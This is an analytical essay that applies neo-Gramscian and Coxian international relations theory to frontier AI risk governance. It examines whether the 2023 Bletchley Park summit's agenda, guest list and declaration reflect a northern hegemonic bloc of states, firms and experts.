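# Frontier AI risk governance as a northern hegemonic project: neo-Gramscian and critical theory accounts

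## Hegemony, historic blocs and the claim about frontier AI

Neo-Gramscian theory, a school of international relations, explains world orders by the consent that powerful groups win from weaker ones, as well as by force. It is named after Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), an Italian communist leader whom Mussolini's government imprisoned. Robert Cox, a Canadian who turned to theory after a career at the International Labour Organization, brought Gramsci into the field in the early 1980s. His article *Social Forces, States and World Orders* appeared in 1981, and *Gramsci, Hegemony and International Relations* followed in 1983. A book review on E-International Relations counts Stephen Gill, Mark Rupert, Adam Morton and William Robinson among the scholars who followed him.

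The neo-Gramscian school has written mostly about the world economy. More recently, some critical scholars have applied the same approach to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments have held summits on these models, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Government institutes that test models, an international scientific report and a set of company promises developed around the early summits. Much of this activity, which can be called frontier-risk governance, aims to address severe harms such as cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control over AI systems.

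Supporters of frontier AI risk governance describe it as cooperation against a shared danger. Critics argue that an alliance of rich northern states, leading AI firms and sympathetic experts has presented its own priorities as the interest of humanity. Few works apply all of Gramsci's concepts to the AI summits, so the full claim is an extension of Cox's theory to a new case, and no single scholar is responsible for all of it.

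### Gramsci's vocabulary

Gramsci wrote his notebooks in prison between 1929 and 1935. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* describes their subject as the conditions for revolution in modern states that had achieved a degree of popular consent. Revolutionaries took the Russian state in 1917 with little resistance from the rest of society. In western Europe, the social order could survive even when a government was close to falling, because schools, churches and newspapers had taught people to take that order for granted.

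In *Selections from Prison Notebooks* (English edition 1971), Gramsci distinguishes two ways a social group can be supreme. It dominates its enemies, by armed force if necessary, and it leads its allies, who accept its direction. Hegemony is rule that rests mainly on this leadership, with coercion in reserve. Cox's example is the business class of northern Europe, which made capitalism more acceptable by making concessions to workers and small traders. In some countries these concessions eventually led to social democracy. The business class was so secure that it could leave government to aristocrats in England and to the Junkers, the landowning nobility, in Prussia.

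Gramsci (1949), in *The Intellectuals*, traces consent to the prestige that a leading group gains from its place in production, but he also describes a state apparatus that disciplines those who withhold consent and is prepared for consent to fail generally. Pass (2019), in *Reexaminando la Conceptualización de la Hegemonía de Antonio Gramsci*, objects that many readers have reduced hegemony to leadership by consent, an essentially liberal idea that leaves out its material roots and its reliance on coercion. Gramsci's text supports this objection. A declaration that every government signs is therefore poor evidence of hegemony unless somebody also has the means to penalize refusal.

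A group reaches hegemony in stages. At the first, which Gramsci calls economic-corporate, tradesmen support other tradesmen and manufacturers support other manufacturers. Later, the members of a whole class recognise that they share economic interests. Only at the last stage do they take their cause beyond their own class and put every question on what Gramsci calls a "universal" plane, so that their own expansion looks like everyone's progress. To get there, the leading group has to take real account of the interests of those it leads and make concessions to them, so its own interests prevail only up to a point, "stopping short of narrowly corporate economic interest".

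A historic bloc is a lasting alliance of social forces that share material interests, institutions and ideas. Gramsci hoped to see one in Italy that joined industrial workers, peasants and part of the lower middle class, led by the workers. The alliance that ran the country after unification was between northern industrialists and southern landowners. They shared interests and controlled the state, but they never won over the workers and peasants, and Cox does not regard the industrialists as hegemonic. He adds that a historic bloc cannot exist without a hegemonic class, so a bargain among powerful groups is not enough to form one.

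Organic intellectuals give a class or alliance its ideas, expertise and common language. In Gramsci's example, the capitalist entrepreneur creates alongside himself the industrial technician, the economist and the organisers of a new legal system. The clergy had earlier played the same role for the landed aristocracy. Priests and scholars usually think of themselves as independent of any ruling group, and Gramsci does not accuse them of lying. He identifies intellectuals mainly by their role in social relations, not by the nature of their work, so an expert's sincerity does not show whether the term applies. The concept is also open to abuse, since a critic can apply it to any expert he dislikes. To justify the label, he has to show who employs the expert, who funds the work, and whose questions the expert takes up or leaves alone.

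Rulers can keep power through passive revolution, which is change led from above that meets some demands from below while leaving the distribution of power in place. Gramsci's example is the unification of Italy, which he called a "revolution" without a "revolution". The Moderates around Cavour, the Piedmontese statesman, built a national state under the Piedmontese monarchy and would not even hint at land reform. Their radical rivals, the Action Party of Mazzini and Garibaldi, hesitated to demand it. The peasants became part of a new state in which the landlords still held their estates.

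Trasformismo is the absorption of opponents and their ideas so that they no longer threaten the order. The word comes from the Italian parliament. After the Left took office in 1876, its prime minister, Agostino Depretis, began to pick ministers from both sides of the chamber, and in time the two parties' programmes no longer really differed. At first the governing class took in opposition politicians one by one; after 1900 whole groups of leftists crossed over. Gramsci writes that absorbing the enemies' elite "means their decapitation". Cox extends the term from people to ideas, which a ruling coalition can make harmless by adjusting them to its own policies.

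### Cox's world orders

Cox calls an order hegemonic when most other states within its reach can find it compatible with their interests. Such an order involves more than relations between governments, because it also links social classes across countries through a dominant way of producing things. When Chinese leaders accused the Soviet Union of "hegemonism", they meant that one state bullied others, which Cox prefers to call domination.

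In his 1981 article, Cox identifies three forces that interact in any such order: material capabilities, ideas and institutions. Material capabilities are the power to produce and destroy, in the form of technology, organisation, natural resources, weapons and wealth. Some ideas are assumptions that nearly everyone shares, such as that states deal with one another through diplomats, while others are rival views of a just order. Institutions stabilise an order. They initially reflect the existing relations of power but then develop independently, and sometimes become sites of conflict. Cox gives none of the three forces priority in advance, so which one drives the others has to be established case by case. He also warns against equating institutions with hegemony, since an institution can persist after the balance of material power has shifted.

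His historical examples show how the three can fit together. From about 1845 to 1875 Britain had the leading economy and navy, and doctrines that suited it, such as free trade and the gold standard, spread abroad as general truths. Between 1875 and 1945 rivals challenged Britain, protection replaced free trade, and no country was hegemonic. The United States built a new hegemonic order after 1945, which was visibly in trouble by the early 1970s. By these dates, which Cox calls provisional, each hegemony lasted two or three decades. Each grew out of a social order that a class had first secured at home. Poorer countries adopted parts of the model while their old power structures survived, as in a passive revolution.

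International organisations are where the theory becomes most specific. Cox lists five features that mark their hegemonic role:

1. They carry rules that help the order expand, and the rules leave room for weaker interests to adjust. The monetary institutions that the Bretton Woods conference of 1944 set up protected jobs at home better than the gold standard had, provided that national policy stayed consistent with a liberal world economy.
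2. They are products of the order. The dominant state usually starts them, or at the least supports them, and it secures the agreement of a second rank of countries before it turns to the rest. Formal equality changes less than one might think, because informal influence follows real power even where each state has one vote.
3. They legitimate its norms. When the OECD, the club of industrial economies, recommended monetarism, it strengthened those in each country who cared most about inflation against those who worried about unemployment.
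4. They co-opt elites from the periphery. Talented people arrive hoping to change the system from inside and end up working within its structures. Cox compares hegemony to a pillow, which takes the blows until the attacker finds it comfortable.
5. They absorb opposing ideas. Self-reliance began as a call for poor countries to develop independently of the world economy. International agencies then adopted the word for do-it-yourself welfare programmes that kept poor people on the land.

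Cox allows one exception to the fourth feature. Delegates from the periphery could be a real threat if an organised political challenge stood behind them. Such a challenge is called counter-hegemony, a rival project with its own ideas, institutions and allies. Cox thought its builders would have to start inside national societies and work slowly.

### The claim in its strongest form

"Project" is the right word for what the critics allege. Joseph (2017), in *The Hegemony of Government*, uses "hegemonic project" for the effort to win support for a programme that serves the leading group, brings in other groups and settles conflicts in that leading group's favour. A project can run for years without producing hegemony, and it can fail.

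Applied to frontier AI, the theory runs roughly as follows. Material power lies with a few American firms, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which control the chips, data centres, money and skilled people that the most capable models require. The US government can exercise authority over these firms and protect them. The ideas are that frontier models may do catastrophic harm, that the harm would fall on all humanity, and that preventing it is a technical task for those who understand the models. The institutions are the summits, the testing institutes, the scientific report and the firms' own safety frameworks.

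Each supposed member of the bloc gains something. The United States keeps its lead in a strategic technology, described in terms that other governments find hard to oppose. Britain, which has less of the industry, gains influence as the host and the home of expertise. Close allies such as Canada, Japan and the larger European states form Cox's second rank and see drafts early. The firms gain a reputation for responsibility and an incumbent advantage, meaning that rules favour established companies over present or future rivals; a company that already runs an expensive safety programme loses little when the law requires one. They also gain from agenda-setting, the power to decide which questions people discuss and in what terms, because ministers who spend time on rogue AI have less time for market power or wages. The experts, who include academic scientists, researchers inside the firms and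 staff of charitably funded institutes, receive money, posts and a hearing for a danger that most of them sincerely fear.

The arrangement is more than mere domination because those outside the core also receive something. Governments in the Global South, a loose label for states outside the richer and historically dominant group, get invitations, training and places on expert panels, but no say over who builds frontier models, who may use them or who certifies them as safe. On this account, control over those decisions is the bloc's vital interest, which it will protect while bargaining over nearly everything else.

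The strong version of the claim is about which problems get selected, and it could be true even if the danger is real and there is no conspiracy. AI raises many problems, including surveillance and lost work. On this account, the alliance has presented as a universal concern the one problem whose usual remedy leaves ownership unchanged. That remedy is for a few states to supervise a few firms with the help of a few experts. The weak point is the assumption that supervision is the usual remedy. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously might equally want to stop the firms from building such models, or to put them under international control, and neither policy would suit the supposed bloc.

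### Observations for and against

Critics can stretch this theory to fit almost anything. They can read a summit that excludes poor countries as northern power and one that invites them as co-optation, but both outcomes cannot support the same claim. Cox's distinction between hegemony and domination guards against this, because outright exclusion and open pressure are signs of domination and should count against a claim of hegemony.

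| Cox's feature | Would count for the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that help the order expand | The rules spread the leading firms' products and practices, and cost those firms less than their competitors | Governments enforce rules that slow the leading firms or take decisions out of their hands |
| Product of the order | The United States, Britain and close allies settle the main terms before others see them | The leading state walks away, or states outside the group write the main terms |
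| Legitimation of norms | Other governments take the frontier-risk vocabulary into their own policy and defend it as the common interest | They sign the declaration and go on with different priorities |
| Co-optation of elites | Officials and scientists from the South join, and the agenda stays as it was | They join and change the agenda, or nobody lets them in |
| Absorption of opposing ideas | A demand for shared control of computing power returns as a training scheme | The demand survives with its content intact, and money, access or votes move |

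These rows should not carry equal weight. Almost any body that strong states set up will serve them to some degree and show their influence, so favourable findings in the first two rows are weak evidence. Absorption is stronger evidence, but establishing it requires the demand in its original form, the version the institution adopted, and some evidence that the people who made the demand then went quiet or joined in.

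Proponents of the hegemony account should decide in advance how to interpret the leading state's desertion of an institution. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild et al., 2024) describes senior American officials attacking institutions at the heart of the liberal order, including the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, so an American retreat from AI safety would have precedents. But Cox requires at least the dominant state's support, and an institution without it does not serve that state's hegemony while the breach lasts. A defender may answer that the bloc has only changed its programme. That answer is fair if the same members keep receiving the same gains under a new universal idea, which the defender should be able to name.

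### Three rival accounts

Other accounts predict much of what the neo-Gramscian account does. They too would expect rich states to set the agenda and large firms to get rules that suit them, so such findings cannot distinguish between the explanations.

Perhaps states are responding to a real danger. On this account, the experts are an epistemic community, a network with shared knowledge and causal beliefs whose advice shapes policy, and governments listen because the advice looks sound. The account can also explain the small membership. Bailin argues in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* that a group of great powers replaced the United States in the mid-1970s as the collective manager of world economic crises, because the main financial institutions were too large and inflexible to do it. By analogy, the states that host the frontier firms would meet first because they are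 able to act. If this account is right, governance should tighten as evidence grows that models are becoming more dangerous, even at the leading firms' expense, and governments with no stake in those firms, including China's, should reach similar conclusions on their own. The account would be hard to defend if the leading governments lost interest while the evidence of danger grew.

A realist would expect states to seek gains relative to their rivals. Governments would therefore promote AI safety when it holds a competitor back and drop it when it slows their own firms. They would restrict exports and access, quarrel with allies who want a share, and give weaker states little unless a rival is also courting them. Cox objects that this kind of theory covers the horizontal contest among strong states but leaves out the vertical relation between centre and periphery. In the neo-Gramscian account,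 strong states need the South's consent and will make concessions to get it, whereas a realist can easily explain years of indifference to weaker states.

Firms may instead each be lobbying only for themselves. A company that sells access to a closed model and a company that publishes its model for anyone to download want different laws, and both will find experts who agree with them. If so, alliances should form and dissolve issue by issue, and a firm's view of regulation should change when its business does. Gramsci placed this behaviour in the economic-corporate stage, where manufacturers support other manufacturers but no group leads the others. The neo-Gramscian claim needs evidence of something beyond this stage, such as a leading firm accepting a rule that costs it significant money and gives it no advantage over competitors, because the alliance would otherwise lose the trust of governments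 abroad.

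## The argument that theory always serves someone

The case for treating frontier-risk research as part of a political order starts from Cox's 1981 article: "Theory is always for someone and for some purpose." Cox meant that theorists see the world from a particular position, such as that of a nation, a class, or a rising or declining power. He thought theory could be more than an expression of that position, because a sophisticated theorist reflects on it and partly gets beyond it, although traces remain. Cox was most suspicious of theorists who claimed to have no standpoint, and he wanted to examine their work as ideology. In a later restatement, quoted in Countercurrents' *Historicizing International Relations Theory Robert Cox Remembered* (2018), he denied that any theory of human affairs was neutral or universally valid. He still expected scholars to try to rise above the circumstances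 in which they wrote.

### Problem-solving theory and critical theory

Cox used this idea to distinguish two ways of theorising. Problem-solving theorists take the existing order as given and try to make it work smoothly. Critical theorists ask how that order arose, whom it serves and how it might change. Problem-solving theory is strong because it holds most of the world fixed, which lets a researcher study a few variables closely. Cox objected that its practitioners think of it as value-free when it favours the order they take for granted. Critical theory can become utopian, so Cox confined it to "feasible transformations of the existing world".

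A scientist at a government institute might test whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. She takes for granted that a company has built the model and will sell it. A critical theorist would ask how so few companies came to be able to build such models, and what other arrangements might be possible. The scientist's results would still be useful if, for example, the model were publicly owned, since it could still help someone make a pathogen.

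Many readers take Cox to be ranking critical theory above problem-solving theory. E-International Relations' *IR Theory* argues against that reading on the grounds that Cox credited problem-solving theory with strengths and never explicitly called critical theory superior. Chris Brown, a British scholar of international relations, goes further, arguing that problem-solving theory has contributed much more than critical theory since the 1980s. Calling AI safety research "problem-solving" therefore only classifies it, and a critic needs a further reason to object to it.

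### Gramsci and Cox in writing on AI

Writers who apply Gramsci or Cox to AI have mostly studied platforms, data and culture. Spours and colleagues (2025) use the fullest Gramscian vocabulary in *Socialized Systems of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They describe a "technological sub-bloc" of large technology companies, venture capital, sympathetic policymakers and major institutional users, which leads a wider capitalist bloc. They name Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Klaus Schwab and the World Economic Forum as its organic intellectuals. They see engineers' position as ambiguous, because engineers build the systems but might join an opposing alliance. They also cite work by Shad on global AI governance and the voices it marginalises, a subject closer to the summits.

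Xiong (2025), in *Beyond the Multitude*, instead describes the alliance as one between the American state and its technology companies. The model comes from Cox's late work, in which world power has three centres: sovereign states, civil society and "Empire", meaning American supremacy and the hard and soft power behind it. Any two of them can ally. Xiong's example of Empire allied with civil society is a $300 million Google programme for charities and other non-profit groups in Latin America, $250 million of it in credits for Google advertising. Xiong argues that activists, cooperatives and independent auditors have failed against the American platforms because they acted without a state. The article's example of a state and society together limiting technology companies is China since 2016.

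Ethan Zuckerman, an American media scholar, looks for hegemony in the models themselves. *Gramsci's Nightmare* (2025) argues that language models learn mostly from text by people in rich Western democracies and reproduce its assumptions. Later models train on the output of earlier ones, which makes those assumptions harder to change. Zuckerman calls the people whose writing trained the models a "historic bloc", a much looser use of the term than Gramsci's, which meant an alliance of social forces. His example of Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company, complicates any simple account of control by owners, because Musk's programmers had to rewrite its instructions when it kept contradicting him.

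None of these three arguments is based on the summits or on catastrophic risk, and extending them to either is difficult. In Spours and colleagues' account, the idea that wins consent is progress, meaning efficiency and innovation under corporate leadership. Frontier-risk governance begins with a warning, so anyone applying their analysis to Bletchley Park has to explain how the same alliance can lead both by promising progress and by announcing danger.

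O'Sullivan offers a possible explanation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He argues that company leaders who warn of disaster present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, which justifies their spending and authority. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". Of all these writers, he deals most directly with governance. He discusses Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the European Union's AI Act and the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and traces the money and staff that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, has brought to AI safety research and government. He names no summit and cites neither Gramsci nor Cox. His account also has a gap, because he writes that this role of guardian requires "minimal regulation", yet the American and European measures he discusses place duties on the companies that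 supposedly benefit.

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) looks more closely at talk of catastrophe. The researchers studied 31 English-language texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release: 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by "catastrophists", 5 by critics and 3 with several views. Both enthusiasts and catastrophists wrote of "humanity" as if AI would affect everyone equally. The researchers argue that this hides who gains and who loses, and makes it harder for those who lose to organise. They also argue that calls for urgent action leave less time for democratic debate and hand decisions to experts. Their point about "humanity" is close to Gramsci's about putting a question on a universal plane, but their theory comes from Reinhart Koselleck, a German historian of political concepts. They quote Musk's 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak,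 then the British prime minister, but do not analyse any summit. Because they chose the texts for their prominence, the sample can show how influential people wrote about AI, but not that any government acted on what they wrote.

O'Sullivan, like Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, relies partly on the danger being speculative, and that part of their case has become less convincing. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues cite GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic as a reason to doubt short timelines, but models have since become far more capable. The point about "humanity" still holds, because a real danger can also harm some people more than others.

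### From a standpoint to a northern bloc

The full argument from Cox's sentence to a northern bloc has to be assembled from several writers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier-risk research has a standpoint, because particular people do it, in particular places and with particular funders.
2. This standpoint influences which dangers and remedies the researchers study. (Needs independent evidence.)
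3. Governments base their summits, institutes and rules on those choices. (Needs independent evidence.)
4. The results benefit the leading northern states and firms more than they benefit others. (Needs independent evidence.)
5. Those states and firms, with their experts, act as an alliance to preserve the benefit. (Needs independent evidence.)
6. Other governments go along mainly because they have come to see the alliance's priorities as the common interest. (Needs independent evidence.)
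7. Frontier-risk governance therefore serves a northern bloc and helps it to lead by consent.

Cox's maxim supports only the claim that the research has a standpoint. Cox explains the word "for" in terms of where the theorist stands, but the argument needs it to mean who benefits, and the two can differ. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, points out that Marx and Lenin themselves refused to infer which class a doctrine suits from its author's class origins. Lenin had little respect for intellectuals, but he conceded that there would be no socialist theory without them. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher's employment is a reason to check whether the research benefits the employer, but it does not show that it does.

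To show that standpoint influences which dangers researchers focus on, a critic would have to compare researchers in different positions. Some evidence counts against a simple link. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing co-wrote a 2023 paper on managing AI risks, one of the catastrophist texts that Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote. O'Sullivan, who distrusts the whole discussion of superintelligence, suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements might limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear catastrophe want the same things. These few cases settle little, but they suggest that people can reach similar remedies from different standpoints.

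The claim about influence on governments is easier to check, since drafts, appointments and dates are recorded. O'Sullivan's observation that the British taskforce included people with links to effective altruism is evidence of access, but it doesn't establish whether ministers would have reached the same view without them. Showing that a firm benefited requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, because a firm that helps to write a testing rule may still have been freer with no rule at all. Evidence that several parties happen to gain from the same policy is also not enough to show that they formed an alliance.

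Consent is probably the hardest of these steps to establish. A government may go along with northern priorities because it depends on northern technology. Xiong reports that American technology companies own 11 of the 20 most visited websites in South Africa, and that these account for 86.4 per cent of the traffic. A government in that position might sign a declaration without agreeing with it, which in Cox's terms would be evidence of domination.

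### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if a critic established all these steps, the danger might still be as great as the researchers think, because the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. A company that warns that its model could help someone build a weapon is also advertising the model's power, but the warning may still be correct, and tests can help determine whether it is. *The Real World of Ideology* (McCarney, 1980) questions the common view that Marx tied ideology to faulty belief. If McCarney is right, a critic can consistently hold that frontier-risk research is accurate and that it also helps maintain an unequal order.

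The maxim also applies to the people who use it. The German philosopher Max Horkheimer discussed a similar problem in *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930), his review of the sociologist Karl Mannheim's work. In Mannheim's account, people had used the concept of ideology to discredit opponents by pointing to their social position. Once they had to admit that their own views also depended on their social position, the concept became a tool for studying everyone's ideas.

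Xiong's article is an obvious place to ask whom a theory serves. It presents China as the example to follow, its author works at a university in Shanghai, and it appeared in the journal of MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university. The Chinese and Russian governments both have an interest in its conclusion. None of this shows that Xiong is wrong about Google's advertising credits. Xiong also reports that other critics of the American companies, including Ulises Mejias, regard China as a second centre of "data colonialism". Zuckerman is unusually frank about his own position. He counts himself as part of the bloc that worries him, and his blog ranks 42,458th among the sources in one large set of training data.

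Nobody can use Cox's maxim only against the other side, because it also applies to his own work. Cox was a Canadian professor who had spent a long career in an international organisation. If he could partly see beyond that standpoint, so can a researcher at an AI company. If having a standpoint were enough to discredit a theory, it would discredit Cox's too.

Cox's maxim is best defended as a guide to what authors leave out, not as a way to refute them. A reader who knows where an author stands can ask what someone in that position would be likely to omit. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues do something similar when they observe that appeals to "humanity" overlook the poorly paid people who label data for the models. Every document leaves something out, but an omission means more when the authors knew about the matter, somebody had pressed them to include it, and doing so would have harmed their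 sponsors' interests. Copyright, for example, is simply outside the subject of a report on biological misuse. But if a summit's hosts refused delegates' requests to discuss the ownership of computing power, the refusal would be worth explaining. This kind of inquiry can also clear the researchers, which is a point in its favour.

### The dispute within international relations

Several objections to neo-Gramscian theory concern its use of Gramsci. In 1998 Randall Germain and Michael Kenny questioned whether his concepts could apply beyond the nation-state. Gramsci's widest definition of the state included both political society and civil society, meaning government and the private institutions that help produce consent. Germain and Kenny argued that anyone who extends this definition to the world needs a global political society to go with global civil society, but there is no world state.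 They also thought that neo-Gramscians had found more coherence in the prison notebooks than Gramsci left there. Julian Saurin renewed the criticism in 2008, arguing that Gramsci had no distinctive theory of the international and that the real target of the criticism was "neo-Coxians".

Ives and Short (2012), in *On Gramsci and the international*, answer from Gramsci's own writing, in which he analysed the Catholic Church and the Rotary Club as international organisations and explained the growth of nation-states by their place in a wider world. Morton (2003), in *Historical gramsci*, responds to the related demand that scholars put Gramsci back in his historical context by arguing for situating ideas both in and beyond their context. *Gramsci, Hegemony, and Global Governance* (2015) instead traces how local and national developments change global institutions.

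These replies seem good enough to permit applying Gramsci's concepts to international politics, and Cox's version could be useful even if Gramsci would have rejected it. For frontier AI, the absence of a world state matters mainly because it leaves coercion to national governments.

Peter Burnham, a Marxist critic, argued in 1991 that neo-Gramscians place ideas and institutions alongside material power and so lose sight of the relation between capital and labour, which he considers fundamental. He would presumably find a study of summit declarations superficial. Cox decides case by case which force comes first, and this is a defensible answer to Burnham. But a critic of AI governance who explains one summit by ideas and the next by profits, choosing whichever is convenient, is not following Cox's practice.

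Worth (2010), in *Recasting Gramsci in international politics*, criticises Cox's followers more sympathetically. He thinks they have confined Gramsci to the study of the world economy and ignored writers on culture such as Stuart Hall and Raymond Williams. Their case studies mostly show elites building a project from the top, with little about how ordinary people come to accept it. A study of who set the agenda at summits can reasonably focus on elites, since summits are elite events. But hegemony in Gramsci's sense includes the consent of the ruled, and summit documents contain almost no evidence about what workers or voters in any country accept.

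John Hobson turned Cox's maxim against critical theory in the title of a 2007 article, "Is Critical Theory Always For the White West and For Western Imperialism?" He charges critical theorists with Eurocentrism because they condemn the West but still treat it as the main actor in world history. The same charge could be made against an account of AI summits in which northern governments act and southern ones are merely left out or won over.

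In reply, neo-Gramscians can point to work on the world beyond the West. Worth cites a Gramscian study of American policy towards the Third World by Enrico Augelli and Craig Murphy (1988), and Mustapha Pasha's later article on Islam and hegemony. Brincat's edited collection on Cox includes a chapter by Randolph Persaud on Third World violence, whose subtitle, "A Time for Broadening", partly supports Hobson's point. An Arabic translation of Cox's 1981 article appeared in January 2026, so there is some interest in the theory outside the north. None of this fully answers Hobson, because a scholar can write about Africa or Asia and still treat governments there as passive. A study of the summits has to examine what governments such as India's and Kenya's wanted for themselves.

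The last criticism is that hegemony can explain any outcome, and some definitions are broad enough to justify it. *Hegemony and International Relations*, an article in the journal *International Politics*, redefines hegemony as "a complex power ecology" and ultimately as a struggle over desire and the meaning of life, and it is hard to think of an event that this definition would exclude.

Cox's concept is narrower, and he was willing to say when hegemony was absent. As Worth notes, Cox argued in a 1987 book that American-led hegemony had ended. Susan Strange, a British political economist, published "The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony" the same year. Their disagreement was partly about what the word meant, since Strange was concerned more with America's power over the structures of the world economy than with consent. Even so, two leading scholars disagreed in the same year about whether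 the same superpower was still hegemonic, and a much newer and smaller case like the AI summits will be harder to judge.

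## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023: who set the agenda

The first AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak's government invited other governments, AI companies and researchers to discuss frontier AI, and on the first day 28 states and the European Union agreed a joint declaration. If the neo-Gramscian account is right, Britain, the United States and their close allies should have settled the main terms first, and the other governments should then have adopted them as their own.

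The mechanism of hegemony would be agenda-setting, which doesn't require outvoting anyone. A host chooses and defines the subject, decides whom to invite, and sends other subjects to other meetings. Delegates can then argue freely, but mostly about the host's question. Every host does this, so a critic also has to show that the choice of subject suited the supposed bloc and that other governments would have chosen differently.

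### How frontier AI became the subject

The idea of a summit predated the companies' interest in it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 suggested a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI. The committee thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. As late as March 2023, Sunak's ministers wrote that it would be premature to regulate the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

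In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak in Downing Street. Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. According to a magazine account on Magzter, which relies on two people with knowledge of the meeting, Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself and inviting them to a summit that Britain was already planning. The executives were shaping the agenda if they proposed the summit, but if Sunak did, he was responding to a public warning that leading scientists had also signed. Either way, the companies had a private hearing with the prime minister months before Britain opened formal talks with other governments.

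In 2025 Sunak sought clearance to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs. The application is evidence of a close relationship later, but not of what he intended in 2023.

The phrase "frontier AI" spread in 2023. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, was also the lead author of a paper that year on regulating models capable enough to threaten public safety. The approach appealed because governments could deal with a handful of models and leave most companies alone, though critics replied that this would centralise power. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft called their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

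Anderljung works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute invited to the summit. He partly fits the description of an organic intellectual, since he helped supply a language that companies and officials came to share. But he and his colleagues want a regulator for the most advanced developers. Sunak adopted their language but not their call for regulation, and said shortly before the summit that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

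Britain published five objectives for the summit on 4 September, and the first three explicitly concerned frontier AI. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government says that formal talks with other countries and leading AI companies also began in early September. Informal contact may have started earlier, but Britain had chosen the subject by the time the formal talks began. The summit would concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. Officials wrote that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation also mattered, but that existing international bodies and national governments were best placed to deal with them.

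The preparatory research was broader than the agenda. *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper the government published on 25 October, has sections on labour markets, bias, the spread of false information and the concentration of market power among AI companies. Its eight outside reviewers included Paul Christiano, who works on keeping advanced AI under control, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. The officials who narrowed the agenda therefore knew about the other problems.

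The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and the Declaration uses the same words. Officials said they based the definition on ones that companies and civil society groups already used. Within a few months, 28 governments had agreed on a term from that fairly small circle. This is probably the clearest case of agenda-setting at Bletchley.

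### The guest list

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees (2023) names 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and 7 multilateral bodies. Half of the 40 industry attendees were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said the list was short because the venue was small and the government wanted a focused discussion. The government also wanted participants who had "already done thinking in this area", a criterion that favours countries with frontier companies and institutes that study them.

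Several of the 46 organisations existed largely to reduce catastrophic risk, among them the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, also attended, as did the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mainly on harms that AI already causes. None of the 46 was a trade union, and only about five came from the South, even counting China and the Gulf as southern. These included the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina.

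More than 100 organisations signed an open letter to Sunak, which Connected by Data, one of its organisers, published on 30 October. They called the summit a missed opportunity and, in the text reproduced by UNI Global Union, "a closed-door event" about systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a Washington think tank commentary, reports that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. The signatories were right that organised labour had no seat, but it is harder to argue that the organisers kept critics out altogether.

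*The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) describes the work on the summit of the Carnegie Endowment, the American think tank that Cuéllar then led. Its staff argued for an international panel of experts and for testing models before release, and helped to sketch out an AI institute. All three ideas were among the summit's results, and Cuéllar sat in the final closed session with heads of government and company executives. Think tanks have reason to overstate their influence, but this is unusually direct testimony that northern experts shaped the summit's content.

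### What the governments signed

The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of 28 states and the European Union.

| Region | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia outside the Middle East | 7 | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
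| Middle East | 4 | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 3 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Latin America | 2 | Brazil, Chile |
| North America | 2 | Canada, United States |
| Oceania | 1 | Australia |

Nine of these countries are southern on almost any definition: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Adding Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates makes twelve. Most of the South was absent, including 51 of Africa's 54 states. The group looks much more representative by population, since China and India alone have more than a third of the world's people. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the Declaration only in October 2024.

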